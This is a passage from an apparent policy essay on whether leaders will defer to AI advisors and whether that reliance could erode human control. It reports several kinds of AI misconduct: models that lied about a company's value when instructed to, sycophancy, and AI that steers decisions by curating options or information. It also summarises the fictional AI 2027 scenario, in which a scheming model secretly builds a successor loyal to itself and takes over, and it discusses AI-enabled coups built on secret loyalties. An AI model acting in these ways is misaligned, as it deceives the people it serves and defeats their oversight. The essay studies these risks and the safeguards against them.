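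4. Trusted goals: no clear improvement. Alexander thinks machines may partly escape suspicions of political bias. But a president would also have to wonder about the company that trained the AI, and greater accuracy does little to settle that doubt. In the garrison example, suspicion of a slant cut the weight that the analysts' estimate deserved from 0.8 to 0.44. An AI with half their typical error, but which she suspected just as much, would deserve 0.48. Even an AI that knew the exact answer would deserve only 0.5.

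5. Low political cost: mixed. An accurate forecast would not have paid for the airlines' security before September 11. An AI might help a leader win voters over to an unpopular decision. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually achieves, but the leader's opponents could use the same tool. Ignoring good advice might also become more costly. The 2007 estimate on Iran constrained George W. Bush because other people had read it, and any opposition politician with $8 could obtain an AI forecast, at least on questions that public information can answer.

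6. Fast feedback: slight improvement. An AI can't make a war end sooner. It could forecast earlier signs, such as whether an army will move its field hospitals this month, and the president could check those before she decides. Success with hospitals would be only modest evidence that the AI was right about the war.

7. A personal relationship: possible improvement. An AI is available at any hour and never moves to another post. Alexander wonders whether people who "get to know" one will believe it more than they believe experts they have never met. Rushing mentions a senior US Army general who said that "Chat and I" had become "really close lately". Whether closeness leads to deference is unclear, since Johnson respected Richard Helms and still pressed his agency for a lower count of enemy troops.

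The historical evidence most strongly supports prior commitment and political consequences as reasons leaders reject better analysis, and a better AI would do the least about prior commitment. It would most improve the advisor's visible track record, but there is little evidence from human advisors that a better record makes leaders defer. Competence alone therefore seems unlikely to stop leaders from filtering advice on questions where they have already taken a public position, though it could matter a great deal on the many questions where they haven't.

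### The case that leaders will keep filtering

Alexander doubts that one more expert would change bad policies, and as evidence he observes that people who already have capable chatbots don't consult them. Every day he sees technically skilled people, including some who are building or investing in AI, post claims that the same AI would immediately correct. This is weak evidence about presidents, because someone who posts a false claim usually loses nothing, and Alexander can't see the posts that people checked and decided not to publish.

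We can learn more from his own behaviour. Two AI systems gave very low odds to the US-China treaty that his political allies were campaigning for, and he rejected both forecasts. He had a respectable reason, since specialists in AI have sometimes predicted its progress better than superforecasters have. The two systems' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most such systems run on models from the same few companies.

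But Alexander could have accepted the forecasts without giving up on the treaty. The forecasts were for a world where his allies were already campaigning for it. The campaign's value depends on how much it raises the treaty's chances, and raising them from 1 percent to 2 percent could be worth a great deal if the treaty prevented a catastrophe. Alexander admits that his refusal is "a bad look" in an essay where he predicts that other people will be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters. A president who had campaigned on such a treaty would have the same excuses, and her career would also depend on the treaty.

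The commenter on Rushing's essay who compared AI systems to today's technical advisors allowed AI more influence. Politicians trust biased human advisors too much or too little. This causes problems but has not destroyed any democracies, and the commenter expected AI advisors to cause problems of about the same size. The commenter had low confidence in this and made exceptions for AI that was superhuman at persuasion or decision-making.

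Rushing, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that two things have kept biased human advisors in check. One advisor can seldom influence many leaders at once, and leaders have mostly judged for themselves whether the advisor is right. An AI that advises a whole government and also does much of its thinking would weaken both protections. The two were partly discussing different kinds of AI, since Rushing had in mind AI that would make AI research a hundred times faster. The comparison with technical advisors is therefore most useful for the next generation or two of AI, and less useful for what might follow.

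### Why presidents attract flattery

Presidents may also find it harder than other people to get honest advice from an AI. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, reached this view after listening to two critical books, one about Joe Biden's decline in office and one about Trump's first term. Some people around a president do want to sabotage her, so she has reason to discourage disloyalty, and honest dissent can look like sabotage. She also reached office through a long run of victories, which probably took luck but rewarded her for trusting herself. When the facts are unclear, she will struggle to judge how seriously to take an objection.

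An AI has no faction to promote, so a president might find its objections less threatening than a rival's. But politics also rewards advisors who put loyalty above truth, and Roger expects companies to struggle to decide how an AI should respond when a journalist asks about the president's health or a policy the AI has criticised in private. In a quick test, Roger instructed several models to tell users that a company worth $10 million was worth $100 million. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o lied, Claude Opus 3 and a chat version of GPT-5 told the truth, and two newer Claude models avoided the question. Roger tried each model only once, so the test can't rank them, but it gives a president some reason to ask who wrote her AI's instructions.

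Companies have made some progress against sycophancy. Anthropic (2026), quoted by Willison, reported that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. People often have strong feelings about both subjects, and an AI has little means of proving them wrong. The same may be true of a president's conviction about an enemy leader.

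A model that doesn't change its answer can also cause trouble. MIT Sloan describes research in which consultants questioned a language model's results. The model apologised for errors but called them minor, kept its original conclusion and argued for it in more and more ways, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch. A president wants an advisor that changes its answer only when she has a good objection. But she may not be able to tell whether her objection is good, and if the AI's persistence annoys her, she can replace it with one that agrees.

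### The case that filtering will end

Rushing expects a politician's trust in AI to grow with each visible success, whether on budgets or bills. The politician's colleagues will have had the same experience, and checking each answer would use up the time the AI was supposed to save.

This argument is strong for questions on which the leader has no settled view. It is weaker when she does, because the trust an AI has earned on budgets may not extend to a war she has promised to win. Rushing's main example is an AI that falsely persuades a politician that a long-serving advisor is secretly undermining her, a suspicion leaders are already prone to. Rushing also notes that an AI can usually frame a claim to fit what someone believes, and doubts that it could convince people of anything very strange. A leader who accepts claims that fit her beliefs is easy to influence, but she may still reject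 a forecast that her main policy will fail.

A more serious challenge to the continuity view is that the AI also shapes the information that reaches the leader. Leaders filter advice through opinions they already hold, and the AI can influence those opinions. In Rushing's scenario, an AI selects a politician's reading and writes some of the letters from her voters. Her chief of staff and a think tank rely on the same AI, so sources that seem to confirm one another all trace back to it. If she had formed her view of a foreign army from such material over several months, she would probably agree with the AI's estimate when she asked for one. She would feel that she was exercising her own judgment, and an experimenter would record no disagreement.

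Human aides already do some of this, as Johnson's officials did when they left the analysts' dissent out of their report. But an AI could do it in every office at once, and early mistakes suggest that organisations don't always check its work. Another commenter on Rushing's essay pointed to British police who banned an Israeli football team's supporters from a match in 2025. An AI had invented part of their evidence, a previous visit by the team. The error came to light because the decision was controversial and outsiders examined it, but few routine briefings get that scrutiny.

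Leaders could also have little choice but to defer if events become fast and complex enough. The commenter who compared AI to technical advisors made an exception for a world so confusing that leaders could not follow events even with rival advisors explaining them, and so dangerous that doing nothing would be disastrous. An essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, goes further and argues that people should hand decisions to AI. One reason it gives is that AI would be better at making hard choices quickly during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build more capable successors.

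A leader in such a crisis might still sign every order. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and points out that either can happen without the other. A president who approves a recommendation every ten minutes, with no time to check any of them, has kept the decisions but handed over the trust. The Patriot crew who had seconds to judge whether a radar track was a missile are a partial precedent. Most foreign policy has been much slower. Obama's officials had months to argue about the compound in Abbottabad, and Western governments had months to consider the warnings about Ukraine. So this argument depends on how much AI speeds up events, which we can't learn from the record of human advisors.

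### Would leaders who defer win?

Rushing also argues that people who distrust capable AI will lose to people who trust it. This competition could change who governs without changing any leader's mind, but elections would probably do it slowly. Suppose that one candidate in ten defers to AI, and that these candidates win 55 percent of their contests against the others. If each election's candidates defer at the same rate as the previous election's winners, deferrers would need 23 elections to become a majority, or about 90 years with elections every four years. Imitation would be much faster, since losing parties copy whatever they think beat them. Distrusting AI could also lead to losses in a war or a financial market sooner than in elections.

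However, competition rewards leaders for deferring to advice about how to win, which may differ from advice about good policy. Alexander expects political consultants to ask AI how an advertisement would affect a candidate's chances. An AI that answered such questions well might advise a president to keep a popular policy that it also predicted would fail. She could follow its electoral advice exactly and ignore its assessment of the policy.

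### Could shared advisors help leaders agree?

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber describes a more hopeful version of the break. It requires AI advisors that people trust, that deserve this trust because they use reliable methods, and whose reasoning other people and other AIs can also rely on. If an intelligence explosion were dangerous, such advisors would tell every government so, and each government would know that its rivals had received the same advice. Goldhaber hopes this common knowledge would make restraint possible. He also insists that nobody should build an advisor to promote a chosen policy, because that would destroy the trust that makes it useful.

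Agreement on the facts would help only in some circumstances. In an invented example, two governments are deciding whether to race to build a dangerous AI. A government gains 10 if it races while the other stops, and loses 30 if it stops while the other races. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Each would lose 100 in a disaster, and each government that races adds its own independent chance of causing one.

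If the advisors agree that this chance is 5 percent, each government will race even if its rival stops, because it gains 10 and expects to lose only 5. Both race, and each ends up about 10 worse off on average than if both had stopped. If the advisors agree on 20 percent, a government whose rival has stopped should stop too, because by racing it would gain 10 but expect to lose 20. But a government that expects its rival to race will also race, because its average loss is 36 if it races and 50 if it stops. Agreement on the risk makes a pause possible in this second case, but each government still needs a way to check that the other has stopped.

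Goldhaber expects the advisors to help design such checks. Cleo Nardo (2026) suggests in *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* that other parties might trust AI negotiators more than human ones, partly because they could inspect an AI's source code. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is less sure that better advisors would stop an arms race. The advisors might instead compete to commit their governments to threats before the other side can. He thinks much depends on whether cooperation problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent, and says he is uncertain.

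Goldhaber lists several of the objections himself, including sycophancy, developers' bias and the difficulty of checking whether advice is wise. The hope also depends on leaders listening. In 2022, NATO allies had access to American intelligence about Russia, and many still didn't believe its conclusion. A shared AI advisor would need more trust from rival governments than the United States had from its allies.

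### Two decisions

Suppose a president's emergency agency has to decide which of 100 districts should receive generators before a storm. Her staff usually misjudge 20 districts and the AI misjudges 10. In one storm, both might misjudge the same 8 districts, the staff alone another 12, and the AI alone another 2. The AI would then be right in 12 of the 14 districts where they disagreed. If the two were equally good and the districts were independent, the AI would have less than a 1 percent chance of doing at least that well. Neighbouring districts are not independent, so a careful president would wait for several storms, but she could still have good evidence within a season.

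Almost every condition favours deference here. She has promised nothing about particular districts, feedback arrives within days, and sending a generator to the wrong place does little harm. Officials might still override the AI too often, as most bail judges did with risk scores, or turn against it after one conspicuous failure. But over a few years they would probably let it decide most cases. This fits both predictions, because leaders have also deferred to human experts on dull questions.

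Now suppose the president has told voters that air strikes will force an enemy to negotiate. She thinks they have a 60 percent chance of working and would order them at anything above 40 percent. The AI puts the chance at 15 percent. If she gives its estimate a weight of 0.39, the average in experiments on advice, she ends up at about 42 percent and orders the strikes, even without any motivated reasoning.

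Her promise makes her even harder to dissuade. If backing down would hurt her so much that she would go ahead at anything above 25 percent, she would have to give the AI's estimate a weight of at least 0.78 before she would stop. She could then move three-quarters of the way to the AI's estimate and still order the strikes, and outsiders would say that she had ignored it.

A strong record on storms would help the AI a little, but she could reasonably object that storms don't respond to threats. She could also rephrase the question, ask another system or decide that the strikes had a different purpose. The continuity case is therefore the better guide to this decision as it stands. The AI had its best chance to influence the decision before the speech, when she had no position to defend and might have asked what strikes would achieve. If leaders routinely ask that early, AI could change many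 decisions about war, even if it never persuades a president who has already committed to a position.

### Signs to watch

Both predictions would be consistent with leaders using AI more and praising it. Even a leader who drops a policy and cites an AI forecast may have been looking for an excuse. The most informative cases are those where a leader's earlier view is on record, the AI's advice contradicts it, and following that advice would mean giving up something she values. Such cases will become rarer if leaders increasingly consult the AI before they form a view, and that change would itself be a sign that filtering is ending.

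| What to watch | If leaders keep filtering | If filtering ends |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that leaders write down before asking an AI | They move a long way on new questions and little where they have taken a position | They move a long way on both |
| Costly campaign promises | Leaders keep them although several AI systems expect them to fail | Leaders drop them early, against their own political interest |
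| Choice of system | Leaders change the supplier or the instructions after unwelcome answers | Leaders keep the system with the best record, including when it disagrees with them |
| Overrides by officials | Officials override most often on politically contested questions | Overrides become rare on contested questions too |
| Reaction to a conspicuous AI error | Leaders cite it for years when they dislike the advice | Leaders compare it with their analysts' errors and continue to rely on the AI |
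| Talks between rival governments | Each side quotes its own AI | Both sides accept forecasts from a system that each has inspected |

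## Could reliance on AI advice lead to gradual loss of human control?

A president who always follows an AI's advice about where to send generators still controls her government, because she can stop using the AI and her staff can do the job without it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to take the decisions back. To take them back, people need the right to decide, an alternative to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

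In a hypothetical example, a government each year gives AI 5 percent of the decisions that people still make. If it also takes back 5 percent of the decisions AI makes, the AI's share levels off at half. If it takes back only 1 percent, the share levels off at 83 percent (5 ÷ 6). If it takes back none, AI eventually makes nearly all the decisions, even if the process began slowly.

### Why governments might stop responding to people

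*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that whole countries could lose control this way. Governments serve people partly because of formal controls such as elections, and partly because they need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. People who are unhappy enough can strike, refuse to serve or do their jobs badly, so even a dictator has to keep many of them on his side.

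AI could weaken this dependence. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies, and used AI for policing and administration, could withstand a general strike. Elections might continue, but voters would have little leverage if the government ignored the result. The formal controls would also weaken as AI replaced human judgment. If AI drafts laws too long and intricate for legislators to follow, the legislators will need AI to explain what they are voting on.

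Humans could gradually lose control without anyone wanting that to happen. A tax office automates to save money, and an army automates because it fears a rival that already has. Each step may be sensible, and a country that refused could end up poorer and easier to attack. Bureaucracies and corporations have long overridden individuals' wishes, but they have always needed people to run them, which gives those people bargaining power.

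Oil-rich states are a partial test of the argument, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing workers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They studied countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway grew rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong institutions. But Norway's government still needs nurses, teachers and soldiers, and AI could replace far more of what a state gets from its people than oil can.

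*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that a gradual loss of human control is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. It also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. However, a leader would have to know that the AI was well aligned, which is harder to check than whether its forecasts are accurate. The essay also argues that societies could deal with problems as they emerge. They could do so only while they still had people who understood the problems and had the power to insist on a solution.

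People might also stay influential by owning shares in AI companies, or by voting for governments that tax those companies. But shareholders' income depends on the state enforcing their property rights, and the state would have less reason to care what they wanted.

Another objection is that people with wise and honest AI would ask it whether they were losing control. The AI might answer that they were and that only sweeping government reform would help, but then decline to assist with anything that looked like destabilising the government. Someone in power would still have to act on the answer. The objection largely assumes that they would, which is in doubt because leaders have often set aside warnings when acting on them required sacrifices.

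In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett questioned whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. The comparison shows that a group can lose relative power and still live well. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who had their own reasons to want food, safety and enforceable laws, and nobody knows whether AI systems would have such reasons.

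### Leaders who defer openly

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, describes how officials could lose control while keeping their formal authority. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems help to build increasingly capable successors. OpenBrain's staff are at first sceptical about deferring to a model called Agent-3 on company strategy, but they become less so as it builds a strong record on short-term decisions. Agent-3 is also sycophantic, which makes it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to judge.

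The president in the scenario is used to people who flatter him and later betray him, and he also worries that the AIs could be doing the same. The company reassures him. Researchers then find signs that the next model, Agent-4, is working against them, but the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it.

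AI 2027 describes a fictional scenario in which an AI called Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted advisor to most senior officials, who rely on it for their work and would miss it as they would a best friend. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. In 2030 its successor kills nearly everyone.

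In an alternative ending, the committee votes to slow down and gets a superintelligence that is loyal to it and gives it extremely good advice. Officials rely heavily on AI in both endings, so deference alone doesn't cause the catastrophe, but it does remove the last chance to notice that the AI has different goals.

AI 2027 makes its argument through a story. The story depends on very rapid progress in AI, but not on an AI with irresistible powers of persuasion. The scenario suggests that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

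Some evidence suggests that executives would defer this openly. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites research by SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives said they would override a decision they had already planned because of AI's analysis. Another 38 percent would trust AI to make business decisions for them. These figures probably overstate what executives would do, because SAP sells business software and executives risk nothing by saying this in a survey.

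Leaders who resist advice slow the loss of control, especially on issues where they have taken a public position. But a leader's vetoes don't prove she is in control. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations and 5 of them are bad. If she rejects 5 but can't tell good from bad, she will on average stop 0.25 bad recommendations (5 × 0.05) and block 4.75 good ones. She would look independent while letting almost all of the AI's mistakes through.

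### Leaders who resist while AI does the staff work

A president can overrule any recommendation and still not control which options reach her. Suppose there are ten workable responses to a border dispute, and her staff ask an AI to choose three for the decision memo. An AI that favours a blockade could list it between a plan she will find feeble and one she will find reckless. She then chooses the blockade without appearing to defer to anyone. Henry Kissinger joked that officials did this by offering a choice of nuclear war, the present policy or surrender. An AI could also skew the options unintentionally. If its judgment of what is workable is biased, the same bias will appear in every memo it helps to write.

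Most decisions never reach the president. Rozenshtein (2025) estimates in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that even a president who loves detail can attend to only 20 or 30 major issues. A president who resisted AI on all 30 would still leave all other decisions to officials and whatever AI systems they use. Officials could pass on an AI's leanings without knowing it, as many of the specialists did in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment.

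Reliance also becomes harder to reverse if people lose practice. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found growths 28 percent of the time before the clinics adopted it and 22 percent afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Still, a ministry that plans to fall back on its human analysts in an emergency may find that their skills have declined too.

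In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that whole governments could lose their skills like this. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises while neglecting slow and hidden risks. Sahoo expects advanced AI to make it worse by promoting whatever news holds people's attention. Governments then spend their money and assign their experts to emergencies, and specialists in prevention leave. Officials hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive. Later generations may want different things from government, but they will lack the expertise to change the goals earlier officials gave the AI.

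This is an argument with a simulation attached, and it contains no data on governments that use advanced AI. In the simulation, a government's capacity to question AI changes each year as follows:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

A government that delegated half its decisions to AI but kept its people in practice would lose 4 percent of its capacity a year, and half of it in about 17 years. The annual rates come from research on outsourcing, organisational memory and individual skills. Sahoo finds that governments pass the point of no return after about 18 years without safeguards, and after about 25 years with standard safeguards, such as a formal right to contest AI decisions.

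The equation has no term that could raise capacity, such as hiring or training, so in the model a government that keeps delegating any fixed share of its decisions eventually loses nearly all its capacity. Sahoo's conclusion that standard safeguards only delay the loss follows largely from that assumption rather than from evidence. The colonoscopy results are better evidence that skills fade, though they don't show that a government couldn't rebuild them.

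A leader's resistance to AI advice does little to stop control from shifting to AI at the levels below her, because she can resist only what she sees. Her public rejections of AI advice might even convince voters that people are still firmly in charge.

### Leaders whom AI makes more powerful

AI could also shift control from everyone else to a leader. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, describes five ways AI could strengthen an American president. Threats from hostile AI could justify emergency powers that never lapse. Automated surveillance could enforce every law, including minor ones that Congress never expected anyone to enforce fully. The government could flood the public with messages tailored to each citizen. Secret military systems could act before Congress or the courts found out.

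Rozenshtein thinks the most dramatic change would be in the president's control over the nearly 3 million employees of the executive branch. Officials now ignore, delay or misunderstand many of a president's orders. A model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts (Rozenshtein calls it "TrumpGPT") could check every memo and proposed rule against his wishes. It could supply a presidential opinion on subjects he may never have thought about, such as wetland permits or organic labels. His staff would occasionally show him a sample of its decisions and correct the model where he disagreed.

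In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a published conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith doubted that a machine could learn preferences as unstable as Donald Trump's. Trump had said he would not have wanted a second strike on a suspected drug boat in September 2025, though his military had carried one out. Goldsmith also pointed out that officials discover new facts by deliberating with one another, which a model of the president's existing views would miss. Rozenshtein replied that the AI would only have to follow the president's wishes better than officials do now, mostly on obscure decisions that nobody close to him has time to watch. Even a presidency 10 percent more powerful would matter a great deal. Goldsmith found this smaller claim much easier to defend, and it is enough to be worrying.

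There is little evidence that any of this has begun. In his lecture, Rozenshtein described how the Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model in 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to its emails. In the conversation with Goldsmith, he was more cautious, saying he relied on press reports and didn't know how far the effort got.

DiNapoli, an American military lawyer, expects the larger change to come from information flowing up to the president. He imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on separate AI agents for subjects such as diplomacy, defence and finance, each with its own classified data. A president with such a model would depend less on officials for information, so she would have less reason to listen when they objected. Most current limits on government AI would not legally bind her, because they come from executive orders and agency directives.

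Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) takes this reasoning to its extreme. Even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to take part in a coup. A leader who replaced them with AI systems and robots loyal only to her would no longer need their consent. The head of an AI company could also build secret loyalties into systems that the army later bought, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. These scenarios require AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, but they don't require misaligned AI, because an AI that faithfully obeyed someone trying to seize power would be enough.

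Resistance to advice may make such a concentration of power more likely. A president who sees independent analysts as disloyal has a reason to replace them with an AI system that reports only to her. She would gain control over the government but lose the people most likely to tell her she was wrong. If the system was sycophantic, she could end up with a badly mistaken picture of the world. She would also have dismissed the people who might have noticed if the system was secretly loyal to someone else.

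Rozenshtein therefore suggests that bureaucratic friction, which supporters of a strong presidency treat as a fault, may protect against tyranny. But it also protects bad officials and obstructs elected leaders with good policies. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) complain in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that the danger has received too little attention.

### Evidence from ordinary conversations

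*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides data on disempowerment, although its subjects were consumers, not officials. The team included researchers from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two of the people who first made the argument about gradual disempowerment. They studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, using a tool that kept the conversations hidden from them. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential of the rest to disempower the user as none, mild, moderate or severe.

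The researchers count someone as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. They stress that this differs from deference. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice loses nothing that matters to her. By this definition, a president might lose no power by deferring to an accurate forecast, but would lose some if a chatbot's flattery led her to reject a correct warning.

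| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, about society and culture | about 5% |
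| The same, about software development | below 1% |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which it could badly distort someone's beliefs. In these conversations, the AI seldom invented falsehoods and more often agreed with what the user already believed. The user then built on its agreement. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to others. They were less approving when they had acted on the advice and regretted it, but those who had adopted a distorted belief seemed satisfied.

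The frequencies are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Many users who came to regret a decision would never have returned to tell the chatbot. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't observe anyone's judgment weakening over months. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, signs of disempowerment increased between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

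This evidence suggests that people give up their judgment most readily on personal and moral questions that have no clear test, and many political decisions are like that. It doesn't measure whether institutions are losing control.

### Warnings that go unheeded

A leader who resists AI advice because she wants to stay in control may ignore advice that would have kept her in control. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, proposed in July 2026 that the world delay superintelligence until 2040. It wants to slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

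Outsiders can't tell whether the scenario changed Vance's mind. But the proposal has several features that have led leaders to set other warnings aside. It would be expensive, nobody could confirm any time soon that it had prevented anything, and it conflicts with the administration's stated aim of technological dominance. An AI that gave the same warning would meet the same obstacles. A president could also suspect that the company behind the AI wanted to hold back its competitors, and might have no way to rule that out.

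### Possible safeguards

Rival advisors are the most familiar remedy. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. If three systems each overlook a flaw in a plan 20 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will overlook it in only 0.8 percent of cases (0.2³). If they all run on the same underlying model, they could all miss it close to 20 percent of the time. Leaders can also use rival advice for political ends. Gerald Ford let Team B compete with the official estimators when he needed to placate his critics, and a president with three AIs could quote whichever one suited her. Rival systems would help more if someone else chose them and the president had to see every answer.

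Governments could also record what leaders and their staff ask. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could refuse to fund a presidential model unless its prompts, answers and logs were kept. Peter Kyle's ChatGPT records became public, but the dispute over Trump's conversations with Grok shows how hard such records can be to obtain. A president might also claim executive privilege, which protects some confidential deliberations. Records would help investigators, but they may not improve decisions, since Danish councillors became more biased when they had to justify their answers. To detect hidden influence in staff work, investigators would need to see the options an AI discarded as well as the leader's questions.

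The evidence for scoring an AI's forecasts is stronger, since feedback and payment for accuracy helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject a chatbot's wrong answers. A government that kept such scores could learn which questions its AI handles badly. But a good score also builds trust, as Agent-3's record did in *AI 2027*, and it can't rule out a lie on a more important question or reveal an option left out of the memo.

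Finally, governments could reserve some decisions for people. Sahoo would do this even where AI decides better, because institutions that stop deliberating lose the ability to do it. DiNapoli notes that American law already reserves certain acts. The Justice Department's legal advisors have concluded that only the president can decide whether to approve a bill. But the law can't stop a president from approving whatever an AI recommends, and Rozenshtein warns that a required human approval can become a rubber stamp. A stricter rule would require officials to write down their own estimate and options before they consult an AI. That would take time, and they might still defer too much, but it would keep them in practice and show how often the AI changed their minds.

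A president who wanted more power could resist any of these rules by vetoing a law that limited her use of AI, interpreting it narrowly, or classifying the systems it covered. Forethought proposes agreeing on the rules early, while each leader still has reason to fear that someone else will control the most powerful AI.
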